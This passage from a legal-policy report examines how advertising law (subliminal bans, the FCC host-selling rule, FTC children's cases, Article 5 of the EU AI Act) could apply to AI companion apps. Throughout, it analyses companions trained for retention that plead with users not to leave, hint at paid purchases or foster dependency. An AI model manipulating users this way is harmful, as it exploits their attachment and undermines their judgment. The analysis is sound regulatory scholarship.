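British law defines the prohibited techniques more broadly. The Communications Act 2003 requires Ofcom, the broadcasting regulator, to set standards against techniques that convey a message or otherwise influence people's minds "without their being aware, or fully aware, of what has occurred". The standards cover programmes as well as advertisements, and Ofcom can fine a broadcaster that breaches them. The words "fully aware" matter because someone can see a message and still not understand how it influences them.

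Article 9 of the EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive bans subliminal techniques only in commercial communications, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes, so the ban does not cover artistic uses. It also requires advertising to be recognisable as advertising, and the directive extends these duties to advertisements that video-sharing platforms sell. The directive does not define "subliminal", and member states must write the ban into their own law.

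Neither ban would normally cover an AI companion. A company that runs a chat app does not need an Ofcom broadcasting licence, and a private conversation is not a television programme or a video-sharing service. The British wording is still worth borrowing because it describes the listener's situation rather than projection equipment.

### What subliminal messages can do

Laboratory experiments have found some subliminal effects, but none close to the sales increases Vicary claimed. Silverglate describes an ambitious early claim by the psychologist Lloyd Silverman, who reported that schizophrenic patients improved after exposure to the hidden message "Mommy and I are one". Silverglate also describes a later review that disputed whether Silverman had established the effect.

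In 1991, the psychologist Anthony Greenwald and colleagues gave volunteers commercial self-help tapes with subliminal messages meant to improve either memory or self-esteem, and swapped the labels on some of the tapes. The tapes did not produce the advertised benefits, but many volunteers believed they had improved in whatever the label promised. The visible label therefore influenced them more than the hidden message did.

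Newer research suggests that subliminal advertising can influence behaviour, but only under certain circumstances, Scientific American reports. In a well-known 2006 experiment, Johan Karremans and colleagues flashed the name of an iced-tea brand and found that it affected people's choice of drink if they were already thirsty. The result suggests that a hidden word can influence an immediate choice when the person is already inclined to make it. Even this limited effect may be overstated, because researchers have failed to replicate other well-known findings about unconscious cues.

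The farewell study offers stronger evidence that visible manipulation by companions works than there is for imperceptible messages. A law that prohibited only imperceptible messages, the weaker technique, would still permit the visible manipulation whose effect has been measured.

### The Judas Priest case

An American court has considered whether subliminal messages count as protected speech. In 1985 two young men in Nevada attempted suicide together after listening to an album by the heavy metal band Judas Priest. One died, and the other survived with severe injuries until 1988. Their families sued the band and its record company, alleging that one song contained the hidden words "Do it".

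In 1989 the trial judge refused to dismiss the case and held that the First Amendment does not protect subliminal messages. The judge found that the usual reasons for protecting speech, including the search for truth and individual self-development, all depend on a listener being able to think about what the speaker said. A subliminal message, as the order put it, aims to influence people's behaviour without their knowledge, so they cannot decide whether to accept or reject it.

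The band won anyway after a trial in 1990, because the judge found that the sounds on the record were an accidental combination and that the families had not proved the sounds caused the shootings. Even a court willing to deny protection to hidden messages required proof of a message's effect on a particular person, and the science could not provide that proof. Fitzer notes in *Do Ozzy Osbourne and Judas Priest Contribute to the Market Place* that the singer Ozzy Osbourne also defeated a suit over a listener's suicide.

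The 1989 ruling has limited authority because it came from a state trial court before any trial. Silverglate criticised it, arguing that ordinary speech is full of signals people do not consciously register, such as tone of voice and posture, so courts would struggle to separate forbidden signals from permitted ones. He was more willing to accept restrictions in advertising, where the speaker uses the listener's emotions to make a sale.

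The ruling gives regulators little direct help against AI companions. A user who reads "please don't go" knows what the message says and can ignore it. A regulator who relied on the judge's reasoning would have to argue that the user cannot properly judge the plea without knowing why the company's system produced it. That much broader claim would also apply to much ordinary salesmanship.

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

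The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act would have banned subliminal techniques, and amendments from the European Parliament sought to add manipulative and deceptive ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The final, wider ban has applied since February 2, 2025. A regulator must establish each of its several elements.

Article 5(1)(a) first requires that an AI system use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. According to the recitals, which explain the Act's purpose, people may be aware of a manipulative technique and still be unable to resist it, so a visible message can qualify.

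The technique must also have the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour. Under the Act, this means appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made. Ordinary persuasion does not meet this test. Under the recitals, common and lawful advertising practices do not in themselves amount to harmful manipulation.

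Finally, the distortion must cause **significant harm** or be reasonably likely to cause it, according to the law firm Wiggin's summary of the ban. The harm can be to the user or someone else, and the recitals allow for harms that accumulate over time. This makes the ban easier to apply to companions, whose effects may depend on months of repetition.

Article 5(1)(b) requires the exploitation of a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, instead of a manipulative technique. The regulator must still show distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not an impaired ability to make an informed decision. The article does not list loneliness. A lawyer could argue that severe isolation is a specific social situation, but the recitals' examples are extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority. The article is easier to apply to children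 because it names age.

| Rule | Who must comply | What it forbids | Must the regulator prove an effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC notice, 1974 | Broadcast licensees | Subliminal techniques in broadcasts | No |
| US alcohol advertising rule | Alcohol advertisers | Images or sounds too brief to perceive normally | No |
| UK Communications Act 2003 | Broadcasters | Influencing people who are not fully aware of it | No |
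| EU audiovisual directive, Article 9 | Media services and, in part, video-sharing platforms | Subliminal techniques in commercial communications | No |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Companies that supply or use AI systems | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques | Distortion (as aim or effect) and actual or likely significant harm |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Companies that supply or use AI systems | Exploiting age, disability or social or economic situation | Distortion (as aim or effect) and actual or likely significant harm |

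The Commission published guidelines on these prohibitions on February 4, 2025. They are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the Act. But according to the law firm Freshfields, they show how the Commission will approach enforcement. They call for a case-by-case assessment. One example is a companionship app that uses human-like emotional cues to make users dependent on it, with possible harms as serious as suicidal behaviour. Another is a game that analyses each child's behaviour and offers unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play.

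The ban applies even without an intention to manipulate, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes, although the word "purposefully" seems to require one. The guidelines include systems that pick up manipulative techniques during training, and a companion trained for retention can learn clingy replies without anyone asking for them. A company could not defend itself merely by showing that no employee wrote those replies.

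The Act does not cover research and development before a system goes on the market, according to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), but this exemption does not extend to real-world testing. A company may therefore build a manipulative companion in its laboratory, but it breaks the law if it releases one that meets the other elements of the prohibition. Testing clingy and plain versions on paying customers would not fall under the exemption.

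The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to *Prohibited AI Practice (Article 5 EU AI Act)*, a compliance guide. The higher amount applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. A small or medium-sized companion company with €20 million in turnover would therefore face a fine of at most €1.4 million. Many companion companies are small, so the €35 million figure overstates their financial risk.

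National authorities do most of the enforcement, and the penalty provisions took effect only in August 2025. The Commission wrote its guidelines before any Article 5 case had been decided, so their examples are not precedents. In a prominent European penalty against a companion company, Italy fined Replika's developer €5 million in 2025 under data protection law.

### When a companion begs the user to stay

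Suppose a company trains a companion on whether users keep chatting, and the companion answers every goodbye with "Wait, please don't leave me". The plea is in plain text, so it is not subliminal, but the user cannot see that the company's system favours such replies because they make people stay longer.

The plea has a good chance of counting as a manipulative technique. It suggests that leaving would hurt the companion, which has no known capacity to suffer from it, and the training target shows the reply's purpose. The company could respond that everyone recognises the plea as part of a fictional relationship. That defence is stronger for a character in a story the user wrote than for one sold as a caring partner.

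Distortion is harder to prove. Such replies kept people chatting in the farewell study, but most of those who wrote back repeated that they were leaving, so they were still aware of their decision. A regulator would have a better case if it showed that pleas led users to abandon a decision with lasting consequences, such as deleting the app or cancelling a subscription. If internal records showed that the company aimed to distort users' behavior, the regulator could also rely on that objective, which the Act accepts as an alternative to proof of effect.

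Proving significant harm is the biggest obstacle. At 80 extra seconds per goodbye, someone who says goodbye five times a day loses less than seven minutes a day, which a court is unlikely to call significant on its own. The accumulated harm is much easier to argue if the same companion also sends messages at night, rewards daily visits and threatens to hurt itself when a teenager tries to break up with it. The regulator should therefore bring its case against the whole design and use the farewell message as one piece of evidence.

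A company might also try to satisfy a ban on hidden purposes by disclosing that it trains its companion to keep people chatting. The subliminal rules did not have this weakness, because disclosing a subliminal message would defeat its purpose. But warnings and "Sponsored" labels barely reduced the chatbot's influence in the book-choice experiment, and there is little reason to expect a disclosure in the settings menu to work better against a pleading companion.

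The old bans on subliminal advertising still offer a useful principle, that a seller should not try to get around a person's judgment, even if the attempt fails. The FCC could apply that principle without proving injury, and a legislature could do the same by forbidding companies to train companions to resist a user's stated wish to leave. The legislature would have to defend the rule as a restriction on speech, with considerably better evidence than Vicary's. The wording of the bans is a much less useful model, because it describes a technique that barely worked, and applying it to visible messages stretches "subliminal" so far that it could cover any advertisement whose purpose the audience had not fully worked out.

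Under existing European law, the most promising case would probably involve a child and rely on Article 5(1)(b). The regulator would still need evidence of distorted behaviour and serious harm, much of which only the company holds.

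## The host-selling rule and the separation of character from sale

The FCC's policy against host-selling keeps characters on children's television from selling products during, just before or just after their own shows. Unlike the bans on subliminal techniques, it covers sales messages that the audience can perceive, delivered by a character the audience already loves. It is the closest advertising precedent for an AI companion that sells things, because it treats the child's relationship with the character as the source of the unfairness. It is also easy to enforce, because the FCC needs only a record of the broadcast and never has to show that a commercial confused a particular child or sold anything.

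### How the rule developed

In the early days of television, the star of a show would often break off, deliver the sponsor's message and carry on without a cut, according to Kunkel's (1984) doctoral dissertation, *Children's understanding of television advertising*. The FCC's first well-known case about a children's programme that doubled as advertising and its most recent one both involved Mattel's Hot Wheels toy cars. In 1969 ABC was showing *Hot Wheels*, a cartoon named after the cars. A rival toy maker complained, and the FCC decided that stations should log part of the programme as advertising.

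In 1974, after a petition from the campaign group Action for Children's Television, the FCC issued a general policy statement. It told stations to keep commercials clearly apart from children's programmes and to stop using hosts and characters to sell during their own shows. The group sued for stricter, binding rules, but a federal appeals court upheld the FCC's approach in 1977.

The broadcasters' own code also prohibited host-selling until it lapsed. By 1984, Kunkel writes, a growing number of stations were running advertisements with characters from the adjacent programme. The three national networks still refused such advertisements, but they left some slots for local stations to fill, and independent stations, which showed many old cartoons, chose their own commercials.

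Also in 1984, the FCC dropped its guidelines on the amount of television advertising and its objection to programmes built around products. Many toy-based cartoons followed. Merchandise had usually come after a successful show, but now the toy often came first. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the FCC had not adequately explained why children no longer needed protection from the market. The court told the FCC to reconsider but did not itself restore the limits.

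Congress restored limits on advertising time in children's programmes with the *Children's Television Act of 1990*, which allows 10.5 minutes an hour at weekends and 12 minutes on weekdays. The limits bind cable operators as well as broadcasters, and the FCC must consider a station's compliance when deciding whether to renew its licence. Congress also ordered the FCC to finish the proceeding that the court had sent back. The FCC did so in 1991, when it defined a program-length commercial as a programme associated with a product "in which commercials for that product are aired".

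The definition did not prohibit toy-based cartoons. A station may broadcast a show about toy cars and advertise those cars at other times, but not during the show.

The regulation usually cited for these rules, 47 CFR 73.670, *Commercial limits in children's programs* (FCC, 2017), only sets the time limits and restricts the website addresses that stations may display. The ban on host-selling in ordinary commercials comes from the 1974 policy, and the definition of a program-length commercial comes from the 1991 order. A legislator who copied only the regulation would leave out the parts most useful for regulating companions. The parallel cable rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *Commercial limits in children's programs* (2025), covers programs made mainly for children aged 12 and under, and most of the teenagers who use companions are older than that.

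The website provisions are the closest thing to a digital host-selling rule. A children's programme may display a web address only if the site offers substantial non-commercial content, is not primarily commercial, and labels its commercial sections. The address must not lead directly to a page that sells or advertises. In *Broadcast Services; Children's Television; Cable Operators* (FCC, 2006), the FCC reasoned that showing children the address of a site that sells a product is equivalent to urging them in a commercial to go to the store.

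At first the FCC also barred stations from showing the address of any site that used the programme's characters to sell. Broadcasters objected that characters also decorate web pages and guide children around them. Industry groups and children's advocates negotiated a narrower version, which the FCC adopted in 2006. This version covers pages devoted mainly to free content about the programme or one of its characters. A station may not show the site's address during or next to the programme if those pages sell products featuring the character, or if the character "is used to actively sell products" there. The site may still sell the same merchandise in a clearly separate shop. To explain the restriction, the FCC cited "the trust that children place in program characters", which lets advertisers take unfair advantage of the relationship.

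### What the experiments found

The FCC adopted its policy before researchers had tested host-selling. When Kunkel reviewed the literature in 1984, he found one direct test, which Atkin had run in 1975. Children aged 3 to 7 saw a Flintstones cereal commercial during a Flintstones programme, during a different programme shown after the Flintstones one, or during a different programme on its own. Of the children in the first group who remembered the characters eating cereal, 25% thought it had happened in the programme, but the first group was not significantly more confused than the others. Kunkel considered the test inconclusive because it relied on memory and analysed 3-year-olds together with 7-year-olds.

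*Children and Host-Selling Television Commercials* (Kunkel, 1988) reported a better experiment, with children aged 4 to 5 and 7 to 8. They saw the same commercials either beside a programme with the same characters or in an ordinary setting, so any difference in their responses should come from the setting. Kunkel tested whether they could tell the commercial from the programme, whether they understood that it was meant to persuade them, and what they thought of the product. His dissertation on the same question used cereal commercials and let children answer partly by choosing photographs. The photographs matter because earlier studies had found more confusion when young children had to explain the difference in words than when they took non-verbal tests.

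Both age groups were significantly less likely to distinguish the commercial from the programme in the host-selling version. The older children also responded more favourably to the same commercial when it appeared next to its characters' own show.

The result for older children is more relevant to companions. Children of 7 or 8 are generally better than 4-year-olds at recognising that a commercial is trying to sell them something, yet the familiar character still made the pitch more effective. Confusion may explain some of this effect, since the older children also had more trouble telling the commercial from the show. But the result is at least consistent with the idea that affection for a character strengthens a sales pitch even when the audience recognises it as one.

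Later research gives this idea some support. A 2022 review, *Advertising and Young People's Critical Reasoning Abilities*, found seven studies on whether understanding an advertisement makes young people like the product less. In five of them, it did not. Six of the seven had some risk of bias. The one study without that risk, of 13- to 18-year-olds, found that recognising commercial intent had no effect on their attitude to the brand.

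Evidence that characters change what children do is less consistent. *The impact on dietary outcomes of licensed and brand equity characters*, also from 2022, reviews the marketing of unhealthy food to children. Two of three studies found that characters made children more likely to say they would ask for the food. Of five studies on consumption, two found an effect, two found none and one was unclear. A legislator could reasonably cite these results to keep characters out of advertising to children, but could only predict without much confidence how much less the children would buy.

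### Fines for a one-second glimpse

The best-known early penalties were two settlements in 2004. Viacom agreed to pay $1 million for advertising on Nickelodeon, and Disney agreed to pay $500,000 for advertising on ABC Family.

The FCC applied the definition of a program-length commercial strictly. On a single day in 2010 it proposed seven fines of $25,000 to $70,000 for breaches of the children's television rules, according to posts under Broadcast Law Blog's *program length commercial* heading. The largest went to a station that had aired a commercial for a memorabilia website during *Yu-Gi-Oh!* that very briefly referred to Yu-Gi-Oh! trading cards. In another case, the FCC counted a whole *Pokémon* programme as advertising because a Game Boy commercial during it had shown half of the letter "M" and the letters "ON" from the word "Pokémon" for slightly more than a second.

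The host-selling rule is harsh on a station that overlooks a detail, but its strictness avoids arguments about how much promotion is too much. Under Article 5 of the EU AI Act, by contrast, a regulator can act against an AI companion only after showing that it distorts users' behavior and causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

### The Hot Wheels case

Between November 10 and December 16, 2018, stations across the United States showed a commercial for the Hot Wheels Super Ultimate Garage toy 11 times during eight half-hour episodes of *Team Hot Wheels*. Sinclair Broadcast Group supplied the programme and the commercials to its own stations and to other companies' stations. The episodes ran at weekends, when a half-hour programme may contain up to 5.25 minutes of advertising.

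| What the station shows in a half-hour weekend programme | Minutes that count as advertising | Minutes over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5.25 minutes of unrelated commercials | 5.25 | 0 |
| The same, plus one more unrelated 30-second commercial | 5.75 | 0.5 |
| A single 30-second commercial for the programme's own toy | 30 | 24.75 |

The related commercial therefore puts a station about fifty times as far over the limit as one extra commercial for something else would. Over eight episodes, the excess is 198 minutes. Showing the commercial twice in one episode doesn't add to the excess, because the whole half-hour already counts toward the limit.

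Stations must state whether they have complied with the limits when they apply to renew their licences, and from June 2020 some admitted that they had not. In *In the Matter of Cunningham Broadcasting Corporation* (FCC, 2022), the FCC proposed fines of $32,000 for each of 82 Sinclair stations and $28,000 for another that had shown one episode fewer, a total of $2,652,000. It proposed $26,000 for each station owned by Nexstar, another large group, and generally $20,000 for the others. Sinclair's stations faced the largest fines partly because the company had received 11 penalties or admonishments for program-length commercials in the previous 17 years.

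The FCC rejected the excuse that the mistake was inadvertent. It also held stations responsible for commercials embedded in programmes that Sinclair had sent them, since a licensee cannot delegate its legal duty to a supplier. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, Sinclair asked for a lower fine because it had reported the violations voluntarily and corrected them, but the FCC refused.

The final order, *In the Matter of Cunningham Broadcasting Corporation, et al* (FCC, 2024), upheld fines totaling $3,334,000 against 19 station groups nearly six years after the broadcasts. The fines covered 113 stations, according to TVTech's *FCC Orders $3.3M in Fines Against 113 TV Stations*. Sinclair's full fine of $2,652,000 was less than four hours of its revenue at the 2021 rate.

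The vote was 3–2, with the two Republican commissioners dissenting. Brendan Carr had supported the proposed fines in 2022 but now objected that the FCC was counting each airing as a separate violation, according to Communications Daily's *FCC Settles $2.6 Million Forfeiture Against Sinclair for $500,000* (2025). According to the 2022 notice, however, the FCC started from a single base fine of $8,000 per station and raised it partly because of the number of violations. Multiplying the base fine by eight would have produced $64,000 for most Sinclair stations, twice the amount proposed.

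Nathan Simington went further, vowing to oppose every FCC fine until the agency had worked out what *SEC v. Jarkesy* meant for its powers, as Communications Daily's *Simington Vows Dissent From All Cash Forfeitures Post-Jarkesy in Kidvid Fine Opposition* (2024) reports. In that June 2024 decision, the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose civil penalties for securities fraud in its own proceedings, because the defendant had a right to a jury. The FCC majority replied to Simington in a footnote that Congress had given the FCC a quite different procedure.

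The Supreme Court largely settled the question on June 4, 2026, when it upheld the FCC's procedure by eight votes to one. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the procedure survived because an FCC fine is not binding by itself. A company may refuse to pay, and the Justice Department must then sue and prove the case afresh before a jury. Until the department wins, the company owes no interest and the FCC may not hold the unpaid fine against it. Companies may now be more willing to refuse. A legislature can still give an agency similar power over AI companion companies, but it should expect the larger cases to end up in court.

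Sinclair settled before that decision, in mid-2025, when Carr chaired the FCC. It paid $500,000 to resolve several investigations, including this one. It admitted no wrongdoing and agreed to set up systems to prevent further violations, according to TVTech's *FCC Settles Kidvid Cases With More Broadcasters*. Other station owners settled that July, and the FCC agreed to renew their licences. The rule remained in place after the case, and Broadcast Law Blog's *Children's Programming and Advertising* still listed the annual certification of commercial limits among stations' duties for January 2026. But Sinclair paid less than a fifth of its original fine, and only part of the payment was for the toy commercials.

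### Why streaming and YouTube escaped

If Mattel's commercial had run before a Hot Wheels video on YouTube, the FCC would have had no case. The 1990 Act applies to commercial television licensees and cable operators, and its findings rest on licensees' duty to serve the public interest, but streaming a video requires no broadcasting licence. *Children's Programming Commercial Limits Violations Result in $3M Fine for Broadcasters* (2024), a note on the case by the law firm Wiley, gives the example of a YouTube personality whose young fans know about his chocolate bar because he promotes it in his videos. The same practice would lead to a fine on broadcast television, according to the note.

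The *Statement of Chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel* (2022) on the proposed Hot Wheels fines acknowledged that the screens around children were multiplying. The law she was enforcing covered a shrinking share of them. Children's advocates had complained to the FTC in 2015 that the YouTube Kids app mixed programmes and advertising in ways that television could not, but no equivalent rule followed.

The FTC responded mainly with advice. A 2023 staff paper on stealth advertising to children recommended that companies use both visual and spoken cues to keep advertising clearly separate from entertainment and educational content. If companies did not separate them, the paper recommended explaining the advertising prominently when it appears. The staff doubted that disclosure would be enough for younger children, who may not understand it. The paper is not binding, and the FTC's earlier attempt at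 a general rule on children's advertising failed.

Companion companies fall into the same gap, so a legislature would have to write a host-selling rule for anyone who operates a companion, whatever the technology. It would also need a substitute for licence renewal, the process that revealed the Hot Wheels violations. An annual signed statement, backed by records the company must keep, would partly serve that purpose.

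### A sponsored product in a reply

Suppose a user tells a companion about trouble sleeping, and the companion recommends a brand of herbal tea whose maker pays the app. This is host-selling in its original form, in which the star stopped to deliver the sponsor's message, except that the user may not notice the interruption. The same rule would work for companions with almost no change in wording: a character may not promote a product if the company stands to gain from the promotion.

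The drafter should define the company's gain from a suggestion broadly enough to include sales commissions and shared ownership as well as direct payment. Unpaid suggestions should remain lawful so that a companion can still recommend a film. Since paid and unpaid suggestions look the same in a transcript, an investigator will need the company's contracts with advertisers and the instructions it gave the model.

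There is a good argument that one paid recommendation should turn the whole conversation into advertising, as one toy commercial does to a programme. Once the companion has recommended the tea, the user cannot know whether its earlier questions about sleep were leading up to the sale. For adults, the rule could require a label on the entire session. But labels did little to weaken the chatbot's persuasion in the book-choice experiment, so banning paid recommendations by the character would probably protect people better.

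The 1991 definition also suggests how to treat branded characters. If a toy company publishes a companion based on its own doll, an equivalent of the television rule would allow the character but forbid it to recommend the doll. On platforms where users create the characters, the platform should bear the duty, as the stations that carried Sinclair's programmes did. Otherwise an advertiser could pay the creator of a popular character, and the platform could claim it didn't know.

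### A labelled advertisement beside the chat

An advertisement for running shoes in a marked box below the conversation resembles a television commercial that follows a "bumper", the short announcement that separates it from the programme. The separation principle allows such an advertisement if it does not use the companion's name, face or voice. The companion should not promote the shoes either. The company can prevent such promotion by keeping the advertisement out of the model's input.

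A television station shows the same commercial to every child watching, but an app can choose one based on what the user has just confided. An advertisement for a high-interest loan, placed under a conversation about debt, may be clearly labelled and still exploit that confidence. Privacy law offers limited protection. *The Persuasion Pipeline*, the Center for Digital Democracy's 2026 report on AI marketing to young people, finds that most state privacy laws leave room for companies to advertise using data from their own users. Maryland's stronger law prohibits targeted advertising to minors.

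Television's limits on advertising time would work poorly for AI companions. Under a limit of 10.5 minutes an hour, someone who spent two hours a day on Character.AI, about its reported average, could see 21 minutes of advertising a day. Because the allowance grows with use, the company would still have a reason to prolong conversations. A ban on selling through the character might even strengthen that reason by pushing companies towards advertisements that pay by the visit or the minute. A fixed daily maximum on advertising would avoid rewarding longer use.

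### The companion's own upsell

An upsell, which prompts an existing user to pay for more, is the hardest of these cases because the character is what the company sells. A television host can stop promoting cereal and still have a show, but a companion app that charges for photographs, voice calls or a better memory has to tell the user about these features somehow.

Atleson, then an attorney in the FTC's advertising division, argued in *Succor Borne Every Minute*, a post for the agency's business blog, that a company should not use people's attachment to a bot to get them to pay for more services or to steer them to affiliated businesses. He applied the same principle to a bot that pleads with a customer who is trying to cancel. The post is one attorney's guidance and creates no legal duty, but it describes exactly this conduct.

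The FCC's 2006 website rule offers a more practical model. It let sites sell merchandise featuring a character, provided they did so in a separate place and the character did not do the selling on the programme's own pages. For companions, a similar rule might say:

1. The character may not mention, hint at or react to a purchase. If the user asks how to buy something, it may point to the payment page.
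2. The payment page may show items for the character, but may not suggest that the character wants them or will be hurt without them.
3. The company may not use what the user says about feelings or relationships to decide when to make an offer.
4. A user who declines to pay may lose a paid feature, but the character may not become colder as a result.

Replika would have to change its subscription screens and how its avatar reacts to purchases. An agency could check compliance by running paired test accounts, one that buys and one that refuses, and comparing how the character treats them afterwards.

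Companies will object that a character who thanks someone for a gift is only staying in the story. That objection is fair when an adult buys the gift on their own initiative, and a legislature might limit the ban on thanks to conversations with minors. The objection is much weaker when the character brings up the gift first.

Hints are a more serious difficulty. A character can encourage a purchase without mentioning money, for example by saying "I wish you could see what I'm wearing today" just before the app offers a photograph for fifty credits. A model trained on purchases may also learn such lines without being instructed to use them. The rule would therefore work better if it also banned companies from using purchases as a training signal for the character. Companies could still measure sales on their payment pages.

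Even with a separation rule, people will still pay for a companion because they are fond of the character. Similarly, *Team Hot Wheels* presumably made children want toy cars every time it aired, with or without a commercial, but the FCC objected only to the commercial. A rule can separate the companion from the sales pitch, but a legislator who is troubled by the paid attachment itself will need a different kind of rule.

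### Existing clauses on chatbot advertising

By early 2026 more than three dozen states had adopted over a hundred AI laws, according to the Center for Digital Democracy, but none focused mainly on AI-driven marketing. The group argues for limits on what AI systems may do to minors, as well as on the data they hold. A few existing or proposed clauses already include such limits for advertising.

Utah's 2025 law on mental-health chatbots lets a chatbot advertise a product in conversation only if it clearly identifies the advertisement and discloses any sponsorship or business relationship behind it. The company may not use what the user types to decide whether to show an advertisement or which product to promote, unless the advertisement is for the chatbot itself. For a companion, that exception would permit an upsell when the user is most vulnerable. The law also covers only chatbots that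 offer something like therapy, so most romantic and role-play companions fall outside it.

Senator Ed Markey's bill, the *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), is stricter and covers AI chatbots generally. A company may not configure its chatbot to advertise to a user if it knows, or the circumstances fairly imply, that the user is under 18. The chatbot also may not recommend a product to that user if the recommendation is "materially affected by a financial connection" between the company and the seller. The FTC and state attorneys general could enforce the ban, and parents could sue.

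The bill leaves two gaps. First, it defines a chatbot as a conversational interface, so a company could argue that a banner elsewhere on the screen is not the chatbot's advertising. Second, it does not define "advertise", and the clause on financial connections seems written for third-party sellers, so it may not clearly cover a company selling its own credits. Stating that advertising includes offers of the company's own paid features would close the second gap. Under the bill, companies also need not verify ages, so its effect would depend heavily on what counts as fairly implied knowledge of a user's age.

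European law covers the upsell more clearly. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits advertisements that directly urge children to buy a product or to persuade their parents to buy it. The directive lists this practice as unfair in all circumstances, so a regulator need not prove any effect on the child. Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied the ban in 2013 to the online game *Runes of Magic*, whose publisher had encouraged players to buy extras for their characters. A companion that told a child "Buy me this dress" would clearly violate the ban, but "I've always wanted a dress like that" might not be direct enough.

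| Clause | Whom it protects | Sponsored product in a reply | Labelled advertisement beside the chat | The companion's own upsell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah, 2025 | Users of mental-health chatbots | Allowed if disclosed | Allowed, but not chosen from the user's messages | Allowed, and the user's messages may trigger it |
| Markey's bill | Users the company knows, or should know, are under 18 | Banned | Unclear | Probably banned, but the wording is uncertain |
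| EU directive | Children | Banned if it directly urges a purchase | Banned if it directly urges a purchase | Banned if it directly urges a purchase |

None of these clauses separates the character from the sale for adults. Utah's comes closest, and it relies on disclosure.

For now, some limits come from companies' own policies. When OpenAI announced its advertising pilot for ChatGPT in January 2026, it said that advertisements would appear below answers, labelled and separate, and would not influence what the chatbot said. It promised not to show them to users who said they were under 18 or whom its systems predicted to be, and to keep them away from sensitive subjects such as mental health. Microsoft, which has carried advertisements in its chatbot since 2023, rules out personalised advertising to users whose account gives an age under 18, but its policy still allows advertisements that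 are not personalised. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it would keep Claude free of advertising. The companion apps Character.AI and HiWaifu carry advertisements.

OpenAI's format is close to the labelled box that the separation principle would allow, and its exclusion of minors goes further than American law requires. The company can change either policy at any time, but users are entitled to rely on a promise while it stands, and a company that broke one could face a deception case under Section 5.

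## Protecting children through cases, a general rule or a statute

Outside television, Section 5 is the main federal protection for children against unfair selling. The FTC has used it to sue individual companies, and once tried to use it to write a general rule on children's advertising. The agency also enforces narrower statutes that Congress passed later. Of the three approaches, only the general rule failed completely, and the reaction to it helped shut the agency down for a time. One of the lawsuits concerned a telephone line on which children paid by the minute to hear from the Easter Bunny, a close forerunner of the paid AI companion.

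### Vitamins, rice and hairdryers

The FTC alleged that Hudson Pharmaceutical's advertisements for Spider-Man vitamins could lead children to take dangerous amounts because the character appealed to them so strongly. In 1977 the company settled without a trial by accepting a consent order, which bound it to stop advertising vitamins to child audiences.

In *Advertising to Kids and the FTC*, a history he wrote while running the agency's Bureau of Consumer Protection, Beales (2004) describes two similar orders from the same period. One involved a commercial for Uncle Ben's rice that showed a young child cooking at a stove with no adult present. The other involved a commercial for a doll with washable hair, in which a girl of six or seven used an electric hairdryer next to a basin full of water. In all three cases, the FTC feared physical rather than financial harm.

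The Spider-Man order comes closest to the idea behind the host-selling rule. No court tested the FTC's theory, which depended on a product that could make a child ill. The nearest equivalent for AI companions would be a character that encourages a child to stop eating. The case against a character that asks the child to stay a little longer would be much weaker.

In a later case over vitamins featuring Spider-Man and Disney characters, the FTC used a simpler theory and charged the makers with making false health claims. The settlement returned more than $425,000 to buyers in 10,144 cheques, or about $42 each.

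### Paying by the minute to hear the Easter Bunny

In the late 1980s, children could call premium-rate 900 numbers to listen to characters they knew, and the charges went on the household's telephone bill. During *DuckTales* in March 1989, a New York station broadcast a commercial in which the Easter Bunny offered stories and a free gift to children who called. Other lines featured He-Man, Santa Claus and Popeye. A call typically cost $2 for the first minute and 45 cents for each additional minute.

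The complaints against two of the companies, Teleline and Audio Communications, appear in the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Decisions* (1991). Teleline advertised a price of $2.45 for two minutes, but its messages often ran longer, so listening to the end cost at least $2.90. To get the "free" gift, a child had to write down an address from a rapid recording, find the telephone bill, circle the call and post a copy to the company. The FTC alleged that these advertisements were deceptive.

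The FTC also alleged that the companies acted unfairly by inducing children to run up charges without giving whoever paid the bill a reasonable way to control those charges. The commercials told children to ask a parent first, but the FTC responded that a warning to the child gave the parent no control.

Teleline's order of July 1991 turned that principle into detailed instructions:

- Every television or radio commercial had to state the price and, within its first 15 seconds, tell children that the call cost money and that they needed a parent's permission.
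- Every call had to begin with a slow, clear message telling children without permission to hang up. Anyone who did so within five seconds of the message paid nothing.
- Unless the company gave parents a way to prevent the calls, it had to arrange for telephone bills to mark each one "CHILD CALL" and for parents to get a full refund on request, normally once.
- The company had to keep its advertisements, recorded messages, refund requests and complaints for three years.

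A third company, Phone Programs, initially refused to settle. It insisted that it already warned children and gave the price (Armstrong, 1991, *Two 900-Number Firms To Modify Ads for Children*). It accepted a consent order the following year.

These lines sold time with a character, and an hour cost $28.55 at the advertised rates. A companion app that sells a child voice calls or photographs for credits has a similar business, although the lines only played recordings, so the Easter Bunny could not remember a child's name or answer a question. The 1991 orders are a good precedent if the app charges parents without their approval.

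The FTC did not object to the characters' friendliness or to the length of their stories, even though every extra minute earned 45 cents. Its orders set no limit on how long a child could listen once a parent agreed to pay, so they offer little help against a free companion that keeps a 12-year-old awake until two in the morning.

### Refunds from the app stores

The FTC applied the same theory to in-app purchases in 2014. It alleged that Apple did not tell parents that entering their password let a child buy virtual items for the next 15 minutes without entering it again. Apple agreed in January to refund at least $32.5 million. Google, whose equivalent window lasted 30 minutes, agreed in September to refund at least $19 million.

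Amazon fought the case, but a federal judge found in April 2016 that its billing had been unfair. A year later, Amazon and the FTC ended their appeals, which opened the way for refunds. More than $70 million in charges was eligible for refunds, whether or not parents claimed them.

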